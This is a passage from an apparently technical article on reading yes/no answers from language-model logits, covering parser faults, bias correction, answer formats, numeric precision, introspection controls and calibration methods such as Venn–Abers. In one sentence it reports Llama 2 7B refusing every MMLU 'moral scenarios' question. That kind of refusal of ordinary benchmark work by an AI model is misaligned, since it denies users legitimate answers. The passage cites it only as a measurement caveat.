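The identical scores were a warning, because the three splits differ in difficulty and a readout that reflects the model's visual input should give different results on them. A stray "yes" in every reply would produce 0.6667, and so would a parser that found nothing and defaulted to "yes". Saving the matched string and its position for each reply makes the two cases easy to tell apart. A fault outside the parser can look the same. When a storage error disrupted a later rerun of mPLUG-Owl2 on the random split, the output was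 again "yes" for every question.

Jayakumar and Thilak therefore prefer the logit readout, which doesn't depend on what text the generation code returns.

### When text is the better evidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recommended the opposite in *Look at the Text*. They tested four chat models on MMLU and classified the replies with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained on 2,000 hand-labelled examples. It could label a reply as one of the options, a refusal, an "I don't know" or a claim that no option was correct. Its labels were right at least 99% of the time on each test set, including replies from Gemma, which was absent from its training data. But the test excluded self-contradictory replies, the kind that xFinder handles worst, because the annotators had set them aside.

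To measure robustness, they added typing errors, swapped words or shuffled the options, and checked whether the answer changed. They used entropy, as in Gabriel and Wang's φ, but computed it from the share of repeated runs that gave each answer and used base-2 logarithms. The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if the runs are split evenly between two options.

| Model | Typing errors, first token | Typing errors, text | Shuffled options, first token | Shuffled options, text |
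|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Text answers were clearly steadier for three of the models. Mistral usually starts its reply with the letter, so both methods read much the same thing. Gemma usually starts with "Answer:", and it scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. Much of the advantage of text may therefore come from reading the logits at the wrong position. Wang and colleagues tried Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second, which helped slightly, but text still did better.

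A model's text answers can also be steady without being good. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios", and because it never chose a letter, its text answers got a perfect score for lack of letter bias.

These results are for multiple-choice letters, and the largest differences came from shuffling the options, which has no close equivalent in a yes/no question. Still, they fit with the InstructBLIP case. A carefully tested method for reading full replies is better than using logits from a position where the answer doesn't occur, but logits from the right position are better than a crude text search.

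### When sampled text contradicts the logits

Even with a perfect parser, the written answer can differ from the more probable one. Suppose a model gives "no" a log-probability of −0.0232 and "yes" one of −3.7727, and the reply says "yes". This looks like a bug, but the probabilities are

$$e^{-0.0232} \approx 0.977, \qquad e^{-3.7727} \approx 0.023$$

so a program that samples at a temperature of 1 will write "yes" about 2.3% of the time. If it asks the same question twice, the two answers will differ about 4.5% of the time (2 × 0.977 × 0.023). At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" comes up about once in 1,800 replies, and at a temperature of 2, about once in eight. Greedy decoding always writes "no".

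Contradictions are much more common on close questions. Jayakumar and Thilak report average gaps between the leading yes and no logits on the adversarial split, which allow a rough estimate of how often sampling would reverse an answer. If every question had the average gap for its group, sampling at a temperature of 1 would reverse about 11% of the true positives, 19% of the true negatives, 33% of the false positives and 28% of the false negatives. A larger share of the wrong answers would change, but there are far fewer of them, so accuracy would fall from 83% to roughly 75%. This estimate ignores the variation within each group and every token except the leading two, but it shows that sampling can lower accuracy by more than many of the published POPE improvements raise it.

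The logits also give a way to tell sampling from a real fault. If p_i is the probability of the leading answer on question i, and yes and no hold nearly all the probability, the expected number of contradictions is

$$\sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

with probabilities taken at the temperature used for sampling. If the sum is 12 and the text contradicts the logits 60 times, something else is wrong, perhaps the parser or the candidate set.

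Greedy decoding removes these contradictions when the reply is just the answer. With sampled replies, a program should store the probability of the answer the model wrote. In the example above, a program that took the label from the text and the confidence from the most probable token would record "yes" with 97.7% confidence, although the model gave "yes" a probability of only 2.3%.

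## How bias, thresholds and answer format change measured accuracy

A model with the relevant knowledge can score poorly even when the readout compares the right tokens at the right position, because models often favour one of the two words regardless of the question. Suppose the margins are +2.5 and +1.5 on two questions whose answer is yes, and +1.0 and +0.2 on two whose answer is no. All four are positive, so the readout answers "yes" to each question and its accuracy is 50%. But both yes-questions have higher margins than both no-questions, so the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1.

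The average of the four margins is 1.3. Subtracting it leaves +1.2, +0.2, −0.3 and −1.1, which makes all four answers right. This is the same as raising the threshold from 0 to 1.3, and any threshold between 1.0 and 1.5 would have worked. A new threshold never changes the order of the questions, so the accuracy it can reach is limited by how well the margins already rank them.

### What the average assumes

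Subtracting the average doesn't require the right answers, but it does assume that about half of them are yes. If μ₁ is the average margin on yes-questions, μ₀ the average on no-questions and π the share of yes-questions, the overall average is

$$\bar{m} = \pi \mu_1 + (1 - \pi)\mu_0$$

which lies halfway between the two groups only when π is one half. Suppose the test had six yes-questions, three at +2.5 and three at +1.5, and the same two no-questions. The average would be 1.65, and subtracting it would turn the three margins of +1.5 into "no". Accuracy would be 62.5%, compared with 75% for the uncorrected readout.

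When most answers are yes, the average margin is above the halfway point, but the best threshold is usually below it, because a doubtful question probably has the answer yes. Someone who knows the share of yes-questions can instead set the threshold so that the model answers yes to the same share. In the example, this labels the six questions with the highest margins "yes" and gets all eight questions right.

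The share of questions whose correct answer is yes may differ between a benchmark and real use. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) studies this problem, known as label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the kinds of input that go with each answer stay the same. Half of POPE's questions name an object that is present in the image, but when someone searches a photo collection for fire hydrants, most of the photos won't contain one. A threshold fitted to POPE would probably give that person too many false alarms.

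The best threshold also depends on the measure. As a control for their other corrections, Jayakumar and Thilak lowered LLaVA-1.5's yes logits by a fixed amount on every question in POPE's adversarial split. Precision rose from 0.866 to 0.922, recall fell from 0.783 to 0.725, and F1 fell by 1.1 points. Because the split is balanced, accuracy can be calculated from precision and recall, and it stayed at about 83%. The model already leaned slightly towards "no", and F1 penalizes extra "no" answers more than accuracy does.

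### Measuring the lean with an empty question

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to estimate a model's bias toward particular answers without a set of test questions. The researchers gave GPT-3 prompts containing a few solved examples, such as film reviews labelled Positive or Negative. Reordering one set of four examples changed the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that occurred often in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

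Zhao and colleagues measure this bias by replacing the review with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", for which an unbiased model should give each label 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. They correct for the bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". This moves the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618, which is the same as subtracting log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 from every margin. Averaging over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, they raised accuracy by up to 30 points. They call this calibration, in the sense of zeroing a scale, which is different from the calibration that ECE measures.

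A placeholder input such as "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both texts, they match, and the model leans towards predicting that the sentence answers the question. POPE would have a similar problem, because "Is there an N/A in the image?" has a sensible answer, which is no.

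Zhou and colleagues instead average each label's score over a batch of real test inputs and subtract that average. With Google's PaLM 2 models, this gave the best average result over 13 classification tasks. When the labels are unbalanced, it has the same weakness as subtracting the average margin. The answer to one question can also depend on which others are in the batch. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that all these methods compare the margin with a reference value and differ only in how they obtain it.

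### Two corrections tested on yes and no

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested both approaches on yes/no questions. They wanted to know whether language models, like people, tend to say "yes" regardless of the truth. They used 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), half of them instruction-tuned, and two balanced datasets. COMPS-YNQ has 2,100 questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" EWoK-YNQ has 2,056 questions that depend on a sentence of context, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?"

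Their readout combines "Yes" and " Yes" using the log-sum-exp rule, and does the same for "No" and " No". They define bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, all divided by the number of questions. This equals 2 × yes-rate − 1, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

Whether models leaned towards "yes" or "no" varied with the model family, the dataset and the prompt. When the prompt was just the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS-YNQ, but three of them leaned towards "no" on EWoK-YNQ. Adding an instruction and two solved examples made MPT lean towards "no" on COMPS-YNQ instead, though it reduced the bias of the other three families overall. Instruction-tuned models were less biased on average.

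Other studies also fail to find a general yes-bias. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on nine tasks and found that putting questions in yes/no form changed the answers significantly, with a lean towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

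Bhatt and Ivanova's context-free correction gives the model only a beginning-of-text marker, reads the log-probabilities of yes and no, and subtracts them from those for each question. Their dataset correction uses averages over 80% of the questions to correct the other 20%, and rotates the groups until every question has had its turn. It computes

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{\log P(\text{yes})} - \overline{\log P(\text{no})}\right)$$

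Subtracting c from the yes score and adding it to the no score lowers every margin by 2c, which equals the average margin. The paper reverses the signs, which would double the bias, but its poster describes a subtraction.

The table gives relative changes in the averages over all 16 models. A change in bias of −100% means the average lean disappeared, and a change beyond −100% means it reversed.

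| Dataset and prompt | Bias, context-free | Accuracy, context-free | Bias, dataset average | Accuracy, dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS-YNQ, question only | −150.90% | −13.06% | −101.74% | +1.36% |
| EWoK-YNQ, question only | −135.96% | −6.09% | −90.57% | +2.12% |
| COMPS-YNQ, with examples | −55.83% | +2.13% | −93.23% | +7.20% |
| EWoK-YNQ, with examples | −207.79% | −0.86% | −106.13% | +5.26% |

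These are not percentage points. A loss of 13.06% would take an accuracy of 70% to about 61%.

The context-free correction overshot in three of the four conditions. It measures how likely each word is to open a document, which probably has little to do with a bias that changes between datasets. The dataset correction removed nearly all of the average bias, but accuracy rose by only 1% to 7%, because moving the threshold changes only the answers whose margins lie between the old and new thresholds. The dataset correction also works best on balanced data, and both datasets are balanced by design.

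Some of the leans may come from reading the logits at a position where the next token was unlikely to be an answer. For "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?", the poster gives log-probabilities of −4.675 for yes and −5.179 for no. These are probabilities of 0.9% and 0.6%, so yes and no together have only 1.5% of the probability.

According to the poster, the correction also needs far fewer than 80% of the questions. For example, 100 questions are enough to estimate the average margin with a standard error of 0.2 if the margins have a standard deviation of 2.

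### Asking for a letter instead of a word

An evaluation can also list "yes" and "no" as options A and B and read the answer from the letter. Zeng and colleagues compared four readouts on 500 adversarial POPE questions. The bare readout compares lowercase "yes" with lowercase "no", and the surface-form readout compares the highest-scoring spelling of each word. The third readout adds "A. yes" and "B. no" to the prompt and compares the two letters, and the fourth does the same with the options swapped. The table gives accuracies in percent, with 95% intervals in the last column.

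| Model | Bare | Surface forms | A = yes | A = no | A = yes minus bare, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 | −20.2 (−27.6 to −13.2) |
| SmolVLM-500M | 82.2 | 81.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 | −22.2 (−27.4 to −17.4) |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 | −16.4 (−20.8 to −11.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 | +1.8 (−0.4 to +4.0) |

To get the intervals, Zeng and colleagues resampled whole photographs, since questions about the same photograph are not independent.

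For three of the models, accuracy was 16 to 22 points lower when answers were read as letters. SmolVLM-256M seems to have chosen its letter mostly without regard to the question. In an earlier run, it picked the same letter before and after the options were swapped on 401 of 500 questions, which changed its answer each time. Swapping the options changed 7 of Qwen's 487 answers.

Averaging the yes-minus-no margin over both orders, one where A means yes and one where A means no, can remove a fixed preference for a letter. If the margin would be s without the preference, and A has a constant advantage b, the margin is s + b when A means yes and s − b when A means no, so the average is s. This takes a second forward pass and helps only if s contains some information about the answer.

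The letter versions change the prompt as well as the readout, so the 20-point drop isn't purely a readout effect. Only the bare and surface-form readouts share a prompt, and their accuracies differ by 1.0 to 4.0 points. Prompt changes also had large effects. Rewriting the prompt as "Question" and "Answer" and reading all spellings raised SmolVLM-256M's accuracy by 13.2 points over the original bare readout. In a 64-question test, TinyLLaVA's accuracy differed by 23 points (interval 5 to 41) depending on whether the options came before or after the question.

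These models are small (256 million to 3 billion parameters), and the largest was hardly affected, but one robust model isn't enough to show that size is the reason. The format can matter for larger models too. Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model ranked images much better when it chose among lettered candidates than when it answered yes or no about each.

### Changes that cancel out

Accuracy alone can hide many changed answers, as it did when Wang and colleagues compared first tokens with written replies. In the earlier run, switching SmolVLM-256M from bare words to letters made 221 right answers wrong and 121 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by 20 points, but 342 of the 500 answers changed.

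Zeng and colleagues also tested 104 yes/no questions from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. For SmolVLM-500M, switching to letters corrected 40 answers and made 39 correct answers wrong, a net gain of one question, or about 1 point, although 79 of the 104 answers changed. (The accuracies they list for this model, 52.9% and 54.8%, imply a difference of two questions.) With so few questions, the interval for the change in accuracy included zero for all four models.

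The two readouts gave opposite answers on 342 of 500 questions and on 79 of 104 chart questions, well above what random noise would produce. Two unrelated readouts with accuracies of 71.8% and 51.8% would disagree on about 246 of 500 questions, and the same calculation for the chart questions gives about 52 of 104.

Opposite biases would explain the disagreement between word and letter answers, with the words mostly giving "no" and the letters mostly giving "yes". Two of the paper's examples from SmolVLM-256M fit this pattern. When asked about a couch that isn't in the image, the model had a word margin of −6.604 and a letter margin of +2.016. For a toothbrush that is in the image, the margins were −4.379 and +6.328. Separate thresholds for words and letters might therefore remove some of the disagreement.

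### Margins close to zero

Rounding can decide the answer when the yes and no scores are nearly equal. Between 16 and 32, a range that includes LLaVA-1.5's average top yes and no logits, the 16-bit format fp16 represents numbers in steps of 0.0156. In bf16, another 16-bit format, the steps are 0.125 (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*). The margin between two bf16 logits in this range can therefore be 0 or 0.125 but nothing in between, so the two-way probability jumps from 0.500 to 0.531.

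Jayakumar and Thilak found eight exact ties among 3,000 questions in fp16. If the gaps between representable values were eight times as large, roughly 64 ties would be expected, and the choice of tie rule could change the yes-rate by about two percentage points. Converting the logits to 32 bits afterwards does not restore the lost digits, so the program has to calculate the logits at higher precision.

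Hardware can also change the logits. Fuadi and colleagues ran Jais, a model with 8 billion parameters, on NVIDIA and AMD processors with the same weights and inputs. Fewer than one in ten logits were exactly equal, yet 93.5% of the model's short replies were identical. The differences come partly from the order in which each processor adds numbers, and they matter mainly when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

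Zeng and colleagues compared a 32-bit run of SmolVLM-256M with a 16-bit run on other hardware. Margins differed by up to 0.137, but no answers changed on 64 questions under any of the four readouts. In two full runs that may also have prepared the images differently, switching to letters lowered accuracy by 14.4 points in one and 20.2 in the other. Image preparation may therefore matter more than rounding.

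An answer can change only if its margin moves far enough to reach the threshold. Counting the margins within, say, 0.15 of the threshold roughly estimates how many answers could change on another machine.

### Interventions that push every answer towards "yes"

A bias toward one answer can also make an intervention look more successful than it is. An intervention that raises the yes margin on every question will seem to improve results on any test where the desired answer is "yes". This problem appears in introspection experiments from 2025 and 2026, in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices.

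In the experiment by Hahami and colleagues, injections raised the margin about as much on factual control questions as on the detection question. Without these controls, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy when its margin was compared with its normal value, although its average margin still favoured "NO".

A fair measure of detection subtracts the effect on the control questions:

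$$\left(m^{\text{injected}}_{\text{detection}} - m^{\text{normal}}_{\text{detection}}\right) - \left(m^{\text{injected}}_{\text{control}} - m^{\text{normal}}_{\text{control}}\right)$$

Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, this difference averaged −0.01, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation for the same model in an appendix, using the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", and concludes that the model's "Yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. A near-perfect correlation suggests the opposite, because a model that recognized injections should change its answer about injections more than its answer about arithmetic.

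Control questions are useful only if they would reveal a shift toward "yes". Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But as the forum post *Introspection or entropy* points out, counting answers can miss a large change in the logits. Raising the yes-minus-no logit margin from −8 to −6 raises the two-way probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.25%, which almost never changes the answer. The same increase from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%.

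Across the 14 open models in the post, injections moved the margin on the detection question only 0.013 more on average than on the control questions (95% interval −0.138 to 0.163). In individual models, this difference ranged from −2.83 to +4.14. Injections tended to push margins towards zero, making both "yes" and "no" answers less confident. Controls therefore need to include questions whose answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", because with only "no" questions this loss of confidence would look like a bias towards "yes".

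*Latent Introspection* used several kinds of control with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing ones such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" The largest change on the introspection question was 39.1 points, although under several prompts the change was larger on the confusing questions. The model also did better than chance at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, which is stronger evidence of introspection because a general push towards "yes" can't explain it.

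The wording of the controls also matters. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found little yes-bias on plain factual questions in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they kept the introspection setting and asked whether the model now felt as though it had hands, it answered yes in 29% of coherent replies at one layer and strength. At the same layer and strength, it answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it answered yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. At some layers, though, it detected its own injections at a higher rate than it answered yes to any of the controls, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of a real effect.

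Researchers can also avoid yes/no questions by using tasks where a uniform push towards "yes" would not help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it answered correctly up to 83% of the time. The model could do both tasks only when the injections were in the early layers.

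## What the readout does to calibration

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02 at the first generated position, with the other 0.92 on tokens that spell neither. The full-vocabulary probability of yes is 0.06, which is the chance that a sampled reply starts with "Yes". The two-way probability is 0.75, which is the chance of "Yes" among replies that start with one of the two words.

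Neither number has to match the chance that the true answer is yes. The full-vocabulary probability is a poor candidate, because reading it that way would put the chance of no at 94%, when the model gives "No" only 0.02. The two-way probability at least has the right form, but here it rests on 8% of the model's output. Valid mass connects the two:

$$P_{\text{full}}(\text{yes}) = M \times P_{\text{two-way}}(\text{yes}), \qquad 0.06 = 0.08 \times 0.75$$

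The full-vocabulary probability therefore depends on both which answer the model favours and how likely it is to answer in the expected format. Reporting the two-way probability along with the valid mass separates these effects.

A low valid mass also makes a low ECE impossible for full-vocabulary probabilities. ECE is at least the gap between the average probability of yes and the overall frequency of yes. If half the true answers are yes and the valid mass is 0.08 on every question, the average probability of yes is at most 0.08, so the ECE is at least 0.42, regardless of how accurate the model's answers are.

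Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested this on multiple-choice letters. The total probability on the four letters depended mostly on the prompt, although they had expected the unscaled probabilities to reflect a model's general uncertainty. With a prompt that spelled out the task, the letters received 99% of the probability in instruction-tuned models, 70% in reasoning models and 24% in base models, which have had no chat training. With a bare prompt ending in "The correct answer is", the shares were 36%, 9% and 59%, respectively. Rescaling the probabilities over the four letters clearly improved the calibration of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral base model.

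### Two events to be calibrated about

The ECE for yes, which tests the probability of yes, and the ECE for correctness, which tests the confidence in the chosen answer, can differ widely. Take 20 invented questions:

| Two-way probability of yes | Questions | True answer is yes | Model's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | yes | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | no | 10 |

The model has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and gets 16 of 20 right, so its ECE for correctness is 0. But the probability of yes is 0.2 too high in both rows, so its ECE for yes is 0.20. The model is overconfident when it answers yes and underconfident when it answers no, and the two errors cancel when the rows are pooled.

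Pooling yes and no answers can cancel calibration errors but not add any, so with matching bins the ECE for correctness is never higher than the ECE for yes. Correctness is the natural target for deciding which answers a human should check. When the score itself is the output, as in a content filter, the probability of yes matters more, and a bias towards yes or no should count as an error.

Papers don't always distinguish calibration for correct predictions from calibration for positive answers. Giovannotti and Gammerman define calibration in terms of correct predictions, but their ECE formula compares the estimated probability with the share of positive answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the positive label throughout.

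### Llama 2 on BoolQ

Giovannotti and Gammerman's experiment shows how much the normalization matters. They ran the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 12,697 BoolQ questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, using 2,541 for calibration and the other 10,156 for testing. They read the answers from two pairs of tokens, " Yes"/" No" and "Yes"/"No", with both normalizations, over a range of temperatures.

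Temperature scaling, the standard repair for overconfidence, normally fits the temperature τ on labelled questions. For a two-way probability, it divides the margin m by τ:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/\tau}}$$

Giovannotti and Gammerman found a different pattern in each of the four cases:

| Pair | Full-vocabulary probability | Two-way probability |
|---|---|---|
| " Yes"/" No" | lowest ECE at τ ≈ 1.8, rising quickly on either side | several dips, with the lowest ECE at τ ≈ 33 |
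| "Yes"/"No" | high ECE at every temperature | lowest ECE at a fairly low temperature |

They don't explain the pattern, but much of it follows from arithmetic. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a token with r others above it has a probability of at most 1/(r + 1) at any temperature. If " Yes" and " No" both outrank "Yes", as one would expect after "Answer:", the probability of "Yes" cannot exceed 1/3. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes, so the ECE would be at least 0.62 − 0.33 = 0.29 for any τ.

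High temperatures cause a related problem for the full-vocabulary probability of " Yes". As τ rises, probability moves from the answer tokens to the rest of the vocabulary, and in the limit each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens gets 1/32,000. So only a narrow range of temperatures softens the model's confidence without moving too much probability away from the answer tokens. Two-way probabilities always sum to 1 over the two answers, so τ can go much higher.

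But τ = 33 is suspiciously high. At that value, a margin of 10 gives a probability of 0.575, and a probability of 0.75 requires a margin of 36. On POPE, the leading yes and no logits of LLaVA-1.5, which is built on a relative of Llama 2, were typically only a point or two apart. If the margins on BoolQ were similar, almost every probability at τ = 33 was close to 0.5. Nearly all the answers would then fall into two of the ten bins, and the ECE would measure little more than whether the average probability was near the overall share of yes. The other dips fit this explanation too, since many answers cross a bin boundary together as τ rises.

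This is a conjecture. If the chat model's margins really ran to 30 or more, 33 would be a genuine correction.

### Venn–Abers calibration

Giovannotti and Gammerman proposed a Venn–Abers predictor, which learns from labelled questions how likely a yes is at each score. It relies on isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Whenever a higher score has a lower share of yes labels than the score before it, the method pools the two and gives both the average.

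Suppose that five calibration questions have margins of −2.0, −0.5, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, with true answers no, yes, no, yes and yes. A new question has a margin of 0.8. The procedure is:

1. Add the new question to the five as if its answer were no, and fit the staircase. In order of margin, the answers are no, yes, no, no, yes, yes. The yes at −0.5 is out of order with the two that follow, so the method pools the three, and the new question gets p₀ = 1/3.
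2. Add it again as if its answer were yes. Now the answers are no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes. Only the second and third need pooling, and the new question gets p₁ = 1.
3. Report the pair (0.33, 1.00), or combine them into one number:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.33 + 1} = 0.60$$

This formula minimizes the worst-case regret in log loss. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives another formula, also derived from a minimax argument, that would return 0.56.

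The method guarantees that if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the member of the pair that matches the true label is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows which member that is, but with thousands of calibration questions, one extra point barely moves the staircase, so the two are usually nearly equal. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that a wide gap between them indicates uncertainty about the probability.

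On BoolQ, the Venn–Abers predictor had a low ECE for both pairs of tokens and both normalizations at nearly every temperature. For two-way probabilities, temperature cannot affect the result, because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, and dividing all margins by τ does not change that order.

It performed poorly at temperatures below 1. Giovannotti and Gammerman suggest that extreme probabilities leave little room for adjustment, but rounding seems a likelier cause. In fp16, every probability above about 0.99976 rounds to exactly 1. At τ = 0.5, this happens to all margins above about 4.2, so their probabilities no longer show which margin was larger. Calibrating the margin instead of the probability avoids the problem.

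### What a fitted correction repairs, and what it hides

Temperature scaling keeps a margin of zero at a probability of 0.5, so it can't remove a bias towards one answer. For example, no temperature could undo the shift towards "yes" that came from reading the lowercase tokens on LLaVA-1.5. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, or isotonic regression could correct it.

With enough labelled questions, a Venn–Abers predictor would learn that a small positive lowercase margin usually means no. The ECE would fall to nearly zero, and much of the lost accuracy would return. But the readout would still use the wrong tokens, and the correction would hold only for that model, that prompt and that mix of questions. It also could not improve a poor ranking, because isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores but cannot reorder them.

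When the tokens have nothing to do with yes or no, as when the audit applied LLaVA-1.5's token numbers to a Mistral vocabulary, the fit hides the mistake completely. Scores unrelated to the answers give a nearly flat staircase, so every question on POPE gets about 0.5. Half the answers there are yes, so the ECE is close to zero even though the readout is worthless.

Giovannotti and Gammerman's conclusion that their method doesn't depend on the choice of answer tokens holds only for the ECE. Their AUROC did depend on the tokens. With full-vocabulary probabilities, the pair without spaces ranked the questions better than the prefixed pair, despite having the worst calibration of all. Anyone fitting a correction should first check the AUROC and the valid mass of the raw scores.

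### Words, letters and confidence on POPE

Switching from the words "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B changed both calibration and accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' comparison on 500 adversarial POPE questions. The ECEs here are for correctness and use 15 bins and no fitted correction.

| Model | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, letters | ECE, words | ECE, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 51.6 | 0.221 | 0.409 |
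| SmolVLM-500M | 82.2 | 60.0 | 0.093 | 0.238 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 66.0 | 0.061 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 87.0 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, SmolVLM-256M's average confidence was about 94% with words and 93% with letters, even though its accuracy was 20 points lower with letters. TinyLLaVA's average confidence would have dropped from about 89% to 74%, nearly as much as its accuracy, which is why its ECE hardly changed.

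In an earlier run of TinyLLaVA, replacing words with letters raised the ECE for correctness from 0.056 to 0.096 and the ECE for yes from 0.047 to 0.134. A preference for one letter would raise the ECE for yes more, because it shifts the probability of yes in the same direction on every question, and part of that error cancels in the ECE for correctness. With words, the ECE for correctness is higher than the ECE for yes by about 0.01. This could not happen if the bins matched, so the difference comes from how the predictions were grouped into bins.

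The same run measured how well the size of the margin separated right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the earlier AUROC, this one is the chance that a right answer has a larger absolute margin than a wrong answer. Using letters lowered it from 0.701 to 0.608 for SmolVLM-256M, from 0.705 to 0.681 for TinyLLaVA and from 0.793 to 0.776 for Qwen. For Qwen, letters therefore made the margin slightly less useful for detecting errors, even though its ECE with letters was lower in the newer run.

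### Overconfident, but in a useful order

Chat models' probabilities are often miscalibrated but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using nearly 600,000 prompts. They located the answer letter in each reply and recorded its probability over the full vocabulary. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not significantly better calibrated (correlation −0.21).

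More accurate models did tend to be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 51.8% for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance, 81.7% for Llama 3 70B and 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Plaut and colleagues point out that a model that always gave 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones would be miscalibrated, but its scores would still separate right from wrong perfectly.

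Using such a ranking requires a threshold, and 20 labelled questions were enough to choose one. The researchers let models decline to answer below the threshold and scored them +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −2 for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 35.2 to 46.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 1.7 to 27.0.

These results are for letters. The dataset closest to yes/no is WinoGrande, which offers two options for filling a blank in a sentence. It had the lowest average AUROC, 57.9%, compared with 67% to 72% on the others. Plaut and colleagues suspect this is because its sentences are deliberately tricky, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached 77.7% on it.

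### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A yes/no readout can also measure a model's confidence in answers of any kind. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called P(True). The model first answers a question. It then gets a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The probability of (A) is the confidence. The original method uses the probability of the letter, but later versions often use that of the word "true".

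Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. When they took the proposed answers from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But when it judged its own answers without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short.

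Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of replies as the reward. The model looked very miscalibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but applying the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Where that works, chat training has enlarged the margins but mostly preserved their order. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that a temperature cannot fix.

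### What later training does

Newer open models show both kinds of damage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. On MMLU, instruction tuning raised the ECE of the answer letters by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. Accuracy improved at both steps. These are the ECEs of three of the models:

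| Model | Letters, base | Letters, tuned, plain prompt | Letters, tuned, chat template | P(True), base | P(True), tuned, chat template |
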